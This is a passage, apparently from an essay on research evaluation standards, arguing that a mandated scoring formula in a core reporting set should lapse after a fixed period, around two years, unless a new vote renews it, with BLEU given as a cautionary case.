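The risk of acting early therefore depends on what a core set fixes. Recording settings does little harm if the measure later proves poor, and publishing raw results lets others calculate a better score. Requiring one formula for a domain that researchers barely understand is much riskier. To limit that risk, the requirement to report a formula could expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless a new vote renewed it. The formula's supporters would then have to produce new evidence to keep it, rather than leaving its critics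 to persuade a whole field to give it up, as BLEU's critics had to.
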